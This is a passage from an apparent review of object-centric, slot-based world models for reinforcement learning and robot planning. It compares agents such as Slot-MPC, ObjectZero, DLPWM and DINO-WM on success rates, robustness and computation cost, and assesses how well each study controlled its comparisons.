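The Atari version with masks used the same labels and tracker as OC-STORM but did no better than STORM, so giving the model the objects' locations isn't enough to produce OC-STORM's gains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to noisy, low-resolution masks. Cutie's vectors come from a pretrained network that takes a much larger image as input than STORM does. No control gave STORM the same features without dividing them by object, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to the division.

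Zhang and colleagues also tried a policy that attends to the objects. In Pong, it took no longer than their usual policy to learn to return the ball, but it took longer to learn to score. They therefore chose a policy that takes all the vectors as one list, which works here because the person who labels the objects also fixes their order. This policy has no attention weights over objects to inspect.

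### Planning with slots

ObjectZero allows a closer comparison because it is built on EfficientZeroV2, an unstructured agent that plans by tree search. It replaces EfficientZeroV2's image encoder with a frozen slot encoder and uses graph neural networks to predict the next slots, reward, value and action. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* reports results on two tasks, with three training runs each. A robot finger has to touch a target before it touches anything else, and an arm has to lift a block. ObjectZero and EfficientZeroV2 performed about equally well on both tasks, and ObjectZero was slightly better than DreamerV3 at lifting.

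That is a tie, although ObjectZero had the advantage of a pretrained slot encoder. The encoder was pretrained on a million images of the finger task or 300,000 of the lifting task, and the one for lifting also used pretrained DINO features. EfficientZeroV2 learned its encoder while it learned to act. A tie is still a good result for someone who wants to read the state, provided that the slots match the objects.

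*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) tests slots on four simulated robot tasks. Its agent uses SAVi to turn the current image and an image of the goal into four slots each. It then adjusts its planned actions to bring the predicted slots closer to the goal slots. Because the whole model is differentiable, the agent can compute how a small change to each action would change the distance between the predicted and goal slots, so it doesn't have to try hundreds of action sequences.

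The search starts from actions suggested by a policy that imitates expert demonstrations, 200 for each of the button and lever tasks and 1,800 for each of the other two. The slot encoder and transition model learned only from random behaviour.

| Success in 50 episodes (%) | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack blocks | Put a nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| Plain autoencoder instead of slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
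| Slots and imitation, no planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Slots and planning, no imitation | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoder version is the best control in the table because it uses the same demonstrations, data and planner as Slot-MPC. Slots made little difference on the button and lever tasks, but raised the number of successful episodes from 10 to 21 on stacking and from two to 11 on the nut task. The results don't show how much these numbers would vary if the models were retrained.

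Most of the benefit probably came from giving the policy slots as input, rather than from using the world model to predict the future. Without planning, the imitation policy stacked blocks in 36% of episodes when it took slots as input, while the autoencoder version did so in only 20% with planning.

DINO-WM's scores of zero are weak evidence about slots. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used one pretrained feature vector per image patch as the state. Its planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again near those. In this comparison, the planner had no imitation policy to start from, and Slot-MPC also failed at stacking and the nut task without one. When Spieler and colleagues set goals only 25 steps away, DINO-WM reached 56% of them in the button task and 10% in the lever task.

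The choice of planner can reverse a result. Zhou and colleagues found that sampling worked better than following gradients. When Spieler and colleagues gave Slot-MPC a sampling planner, its success rate fell to 4% on the button and lever tasks and zero on the others, even with the imitation policy's help. They suspect that sampling tries actions unlike those in the training data, where the transition model predicts unreliably. Small gradient steps stay closer to the experts' actions.

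### Good predictions but no lifting

Ferraro and colleagues expected that separate position, size and appearance values for each object would make a policy easier to learn. They built DLPWM by adding actions, rewards and a policy to a model made of latent particles. They compared it with DreamerV3 on a cube-lifting task, using two training runs.

DLPWM and DreamerV3 predicted about equally well. Over 15 steps, both had an LPIPS error of 0.08 on the cube task. In a second environment, where some combinations of shape and colour were new, both had an error of 0.118. DLPWM reconstructed the images somewhat better in both environments.

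DLPWM's policies learned to reach the cube within the first 100,000 steps but had trouble grasping and lifting it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3's. Ferraro and colleagues combined the particles with a graph neural network and, separately, with a transformer, and both versions had the same problem. Such a weakness could easily go unnoticed in the image scores, since the gripper and the cube cover few pixels.

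Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the particles become unreliable during contact. The values for an object began to shift up to ten frames before the arm touched it, which would give the policy misleading information just when it needs to close the gripper. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that the shifts and the failed grasps happen in the same phase of the task. A stronger test would be to remove the shifts and see whether the policy learns to lift. The researchers propose smoothing each particle's values over time but did not test this.

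Models that divide the state into objects can avoid this failure. ObjectZero and SOLD, which use slots instead of particles, both learned to lift blocks, and ObjectZero did so about as well as EfficientZeroV2.

### Better slots and better planning

Nazirjonov and colleagues found that planning success on the PushT task rose with FG-ARI (a correlation of 0.96) across stages of training for the slot encoder SlotContrast. In PushT, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The gains in planning success levelled off once the slots separated the objects well.

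They also compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR, which often splits objects or mixes them with the background. Some earlier slot models needed both slot masking, which hides slots during training as in Causal-JEPA, and proprioception, meaning direct readings of the agent's own state. The table shows how often each combination solved PushT.

| Success on PushT (%) | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
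|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| SlotContrast with proprioception | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VideoSAUR with proprioception | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

With SlotContrast, the simplest version did as well as any other, within the variation between its three runs. VideoSAUR needed both additions to reach the same level. Hiding slots made planning worse whenever the model had no proprioception. Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that hidden-slot training relies on a shortcut through the proprioceptive readings and doesn't teach the model much about how objects interact.

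The SlotContrast encoder used newer pretrained features, DINOv3 instead of DINOv2, so the 10-point difference between 84.7% and 74.7% isn't due only to better binding. The comparison across stages of training doesn't have this problem, because the features stayed the same.

An agent's success rate also doesn't show whether its slots are safe to read as objects. VideoSAUR's slots were visibly broken, but planning with it still solved PushT 74.7% of the time, compared with 2% for random actions.

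The other task, moving a cube with a robot arm, was less informative because random actions succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the slot model. The test checks only whether the cube ends up within 4 cm of its target, and the arm can finish anywhere. FG-ARI was also a poor guide because the large arm dominates the score.

### Slots or pretrained features?

Nazirjonov and colleagues then varied the background and the colours, sizes and shapes of objects in PushT without retraining the models. They compared the SlotContrast model with DINO-WM, which has pretrained features but no slots, and LeWorldModel, which has neither.

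When the objects' appearance changed, the slot model did best, DINO-WM got moderately worse and LeWorldModel got much worse. A new background colour was difficult for all three, most of all for LeWorldModel. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates, while a new floor colour or camera angle reduced LeWorldModel's success rate almost to that of random actions.

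DINO-WM's results suggest that most of the slot model's robustness in planning comes from the pretrained features. If Nazirjonov and colleagues had tested only the slot model and LeWorldModel, slots would have seemed to make planning far more robust. Slots may add a little robustness in PushT, but the newer DINOv3 features could also explain that gain.

Every model failed when the T-shaped block was replaced with an L, a square or a bar, whether it used slots or pretrained features. Each shape turns differently when the pusher touches it, and dividing the scene into objects didn't enable the transition model to predict how new shapes would respond to contact.

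The next table shows how well the main comparisons controlled for other differences.

| Comparison | Pretrained features | Labels or demonstrations | Data | Computation and tuning | Result with objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues: slots and image regions | Both | None | Same | Same policy algorithm | Much better at odd-one-out, otherwise similar or worse |
| Zhang and colleagues: OC-STORM and STORM | OC-STORM only | OC-STORM only | Same amount of play | Same settings, longer training time | Better in most games |
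| *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*: ObjectZero and EfficientZeroV2 | ObjectZero only | None | Extra images for ObjectZero | Nearly the same settings | About equal |
| Spieler and colleagues: slots and autoencoder | Neither | Same demonstrations | Same | Same planner and policy design | Better on two of four tasks |
| Ferraro and colleagues: DLPWM and DreamerV3 | Neither | None | Same offline data | Different designs, tuning not described | Worse |
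| Nazirjonov and colleagues: slots and DINO-WM | Both, different versions | None | Same | Same planner budget | Similar or slightly more robust |

The strongest evidence that slots themselves help an agent comes from the comparison with an autoencoder and from the odd-one-out tasks. SOLD adds further evidence, since its version without slots did very badly on such tasks. All of these tests used simple simulated scenes. For more complex images, Dyn-O gave DreamerV3 the same pretrained features as its own slots, but that experiment compared predictions, not agent performance.

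The missing experiment would train world models with and without slots, each with and without the same pretrained features, on the same tasks. It would also need enough training runs to tell a real difference from chance, since most of these studies used only two or three.

### Speed and memory

Planning takes much less computation and memory with slots than with patches. Slot-MPC's state has $4 \times 128 = 512$ numbers, while the DINO-WM state in the same study has $196 \times 384 = 75{,}264$. At four bytes per number, a state takes up about 2 kilobytes with slots and 300 with patches. A planner that tries 300 action sequences of five steps each must predict 1,500 states, which take up about 3 megabytes with slots and 450 with patches. Causal-JEPA plans with about 1% of the input features that a patch model needs.

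On the button and lever tasks, Slot-MPC took 0.42 seconds to plan a step and DINO-WM took 144. Part of this difference comes from the planner rather than the slots. Slot-MPC took 4.22 seconds with a sampling planner, so planning with gradients made it ten times faster. The remaining factor of 34 comes from its smaller state and any differences between its sampling planner and DINO-WM's.

Slots can add work for the planner. If their order can change, the planner has to match each predicted slot to a goal slot before measuring the distance between them. Otherwise, a plan that puts two blocks in the right places could score poorly just because one block is in slot 1 of the prediction and slot 2 of the goal. Slot-MPC and VideoSAUR-based planners repeat this matching as they plan. SlotContrast keeps the order stable enough to skip this step.

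Object-based models usually need more computation than an unstructured model that already has a compact state. On one GPU, training on an Atari game took 3.67 hours with STORM and 6.27 hours with OC-STORM using three objects. On a faster GPU, one training step took 180 milliseconds with two objects and 332 with ten, mostly because rollouts became slower. Running Cutie added 11 to 15 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for real-time play.

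LeWorldModel keeps its state small without slots, using a single vector of 192 numbers, fewer than Slot-MPC's four slots combined. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and, given equal computation, does better on both PushT and the cube task. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose slots over patches, but not over a single vector.
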